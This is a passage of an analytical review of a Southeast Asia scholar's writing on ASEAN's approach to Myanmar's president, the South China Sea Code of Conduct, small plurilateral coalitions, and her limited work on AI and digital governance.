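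Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing visited India, China, Laos, Thailand, Russia and Vietnam within five months of becoming president, DW reported. Cambodia was next, and on 11 September he met Hun Sen, its acting head of state, in Phnom Penh. They discussed trade, investment, tourism and links between their legislatures, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, Myanmar Leaders Discuss Ways to Strengthen Bilateral Ties* (2026). In response, Lin and Chhay Lim argue in *The Diplomatic Limits of Cambodia's Engagement with Myanmar* that Myanmar is using such visits to look like a normal ASEAN member again while the bloc's collective restrictions formally remain.

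Lin had written about the subject before. In January 2022, days after Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, visited Myanmar's generals, she and her ISEAS colleague Moe Thuzar wrote about the need to balance pressure and diplomacy.

Yuyun Wahyuningrum also opposes the bilateral approach, arguing in *Asean's side deals in Myanmar risk missing where the power truly lies* (2026) that members are trading collective leverage for isolated bargains and losing sight of changes on the ground. Frontier Myanmar's *Cambodia has nothing to gain from Min Aung Hlaing's visit* (2026) argues more bluntly that Phnom Penh's invitation risked legitimising a murderous regime and damaging Cambodia's own reputation.

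ASEAN's remaining leverage is less certain. Moe Thuzar and Kyaw Yin Hlaing think its options are limited, and write in The Straits Times' *What to do with Myanmar?* (2026) that President Min Aung Hlaing's travels have made its members look divided. Thailand's prime minister gave him a ceremonial welcome in August, and such welcomes from neighbours weaken the effect of a ban from summits.

Lin has conceded part of this, writing with her co-authors in October 2025 that ASEAN was unlikely to influence Myanmar's internal politics. Her case for withholding full representation is therefore stronger as a defence of ASEAN's credibility than as a plan for changing Myanmar. Still, Min Aung Hlaing's government is asking for full representation, so it evidently values the seat. ASEAN would lose that leverage if it readmitted Myanmar first.

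### A code for the South China Sea

China's claims to most of the South China Sea overlap with those of several ASEAN members. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled largely in favour of the Philippines in a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), but China rejects the ruling. ASEAN and China have been negotiating a Code of Conduct since 2018, and in 2023 they agreed to try to finish within three years. ASEAN wants the code to be legally binding, because a non-binding declaration from 2002 has not prevented repeated incidents.

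In *The 2016 South China Sea Award*, published after the ruling's tenth anniversary in July 2026, Lin and Huynh doubt that making a code legally binding would be enough on its own. UNCLOS is binding, and China was among its first signatories. The treaty allows states to opt out of compulsory settlement for certain kinds of dispute, and China says its opt-out covered the Philippine case. The tribunal disagreed. So two sides bound by the same text can still disagree about what it requires and who may decide.

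The 2002 declaration includes a promise to settle disputes through negotiations between the states directly concerned. China cited that promise to argue that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, although the declaration was only political. A binding code with similar wording could strengthen that argument, so Lin and Huynh want the code to spell out how it relates to the rights and procedures that states already have under UNCLOS.

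Lin and Huynh also ask negotiators to pay more attention to working arrangements, such as clear communication channels, regular consultation and review, and a way to manage disagreements. The code will not decide who owns which reef. Lin and Huynh would judge it by whether it lowers the risk of clashes and encourages restraint.

This is sensible, but the difficulty they describe also applies to their remedy. A government that disregards a ruling can also leave a hotline unanswered, and they give no example of a procedure that has restrained China in these waters.

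Another of Lin's regular co-authors has a more favourable view of the award. Bautista and Arugay, in *The 2016 South China Sea Arbitration Award Did Not Fail*, argue that it helped make the law of the sea the region's main framework for contesting maritime claims, despite China's rejection. Fulcrum's *The 2016 South China Sea Ruling at Nine* gives some evidence for this. Several Southeast Asian claimants have relied on the tribunal's reasoning in diplomatic notes to China, and this has moved them towards a common position. Lin and Huynh agree that the award is an important reference for some claimants, but stress that it sharpened the differences with China. The two views are compatible, but those differences are the larger problem for a code that needs China's consent.

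The timetable has also slipped. In July, Huynh and colleagues wrote that negotiators expected to finalise the code at the November summit. Just before the summit opened, analysts in CNA's *ASEAN leaders gather in Manila with South China Sea, Myanmar in focus* (2026) thought an agreement was unlikely by the end of the year.

### Small coalitions and digital rules

In *Southeast Asia: Not Choosing Sides but Options* (Fulcrum, May 2026), Lin and Melinda Martinus argue that if ASEAN's eleven governments are slow to agree, a few willing ones can start without the rest. They favour plurilateral arrangements, in which a handful of states cooperate on one issue outside a full regional or global body. They borrow the term "variable geometry" from Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, to describe cooperation in which the members change with the issue.

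Lin and Martinus argue that small groups of countries can coordinate faster, build technical skills and create trust, and can keep rules-based cooperation going while larger institutions are stuck. They also expect these groups to be less openly geopolitical than an alliance, because each forms around a practical problem. Their trade example is the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership, which Singapore founded with the United Arab Emirates, New Zealand and Switzerland. For energy, they cite the Asia Zero Emission Community, in which ASEAN countries work with Japan and Australia to cut emissions.

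Lin and Martinus insist that such groups complement ASEAN and do not replace it. They do not say what would stop a successful coalition from drawing ministers' time and money away from the bloc, a worry that the organisers of the 2024 ASEAN Roundtable had raised. Forming the coalitions inside ASEAN is one way to avoid this. The Lowy Institute's *Pathfinding lets Singapore lead on economic security without dividing ASEAN*, from 3 December 2026, argues that deeper economic integration may depend on willing members moving first. The two ideas are compatible, though Lin and Martinus's examples all extend beyond the region.

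Lin and Martinus's example from digital governance is the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 group of rich democracies began it in 2023, when Japan held the presidency, and it produced voluntary guidelines for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan has since brought in other countries, and in the one sentence they give the process, Lin and Martinus value its inclusion of several from the Global South. It fits their claim about geopolitics less well than the energy example does, since the G7 wrote the guidelines and China is not a G7 member.

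Lin has published little else on AI. In the article on Trump's Manila visit, she and Arugay mention that the Democrats, who had just won both houses of Congress, could press for tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China. They do not discuss how Southeast Asia should govern AI.

Lin also writes only briefly about digital trade. At the Kuala Lumpur summit in October 2025, ASEAN announced that it had substantially concluded negotiations on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is to cover data flows, e-commerce and digital payments (The Star, *Beyond the summitry*, 2025). Lin and colleagues left the agreement out of their seven takeaways from the summit. They mention the digital economy only as a newer topic in two upgraded trade agreements, and do not mention AI or the ASEAN AI Safety Network, a plan for members to cooperate on AI safety. Lin is not known to have published any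 remarks on the network, and her only known work on the digital agreement is the survey question about it.

The centre's specialist work on AI governance is by Kristina Fong, and Fong's conclusions should not be taken as Lin's.
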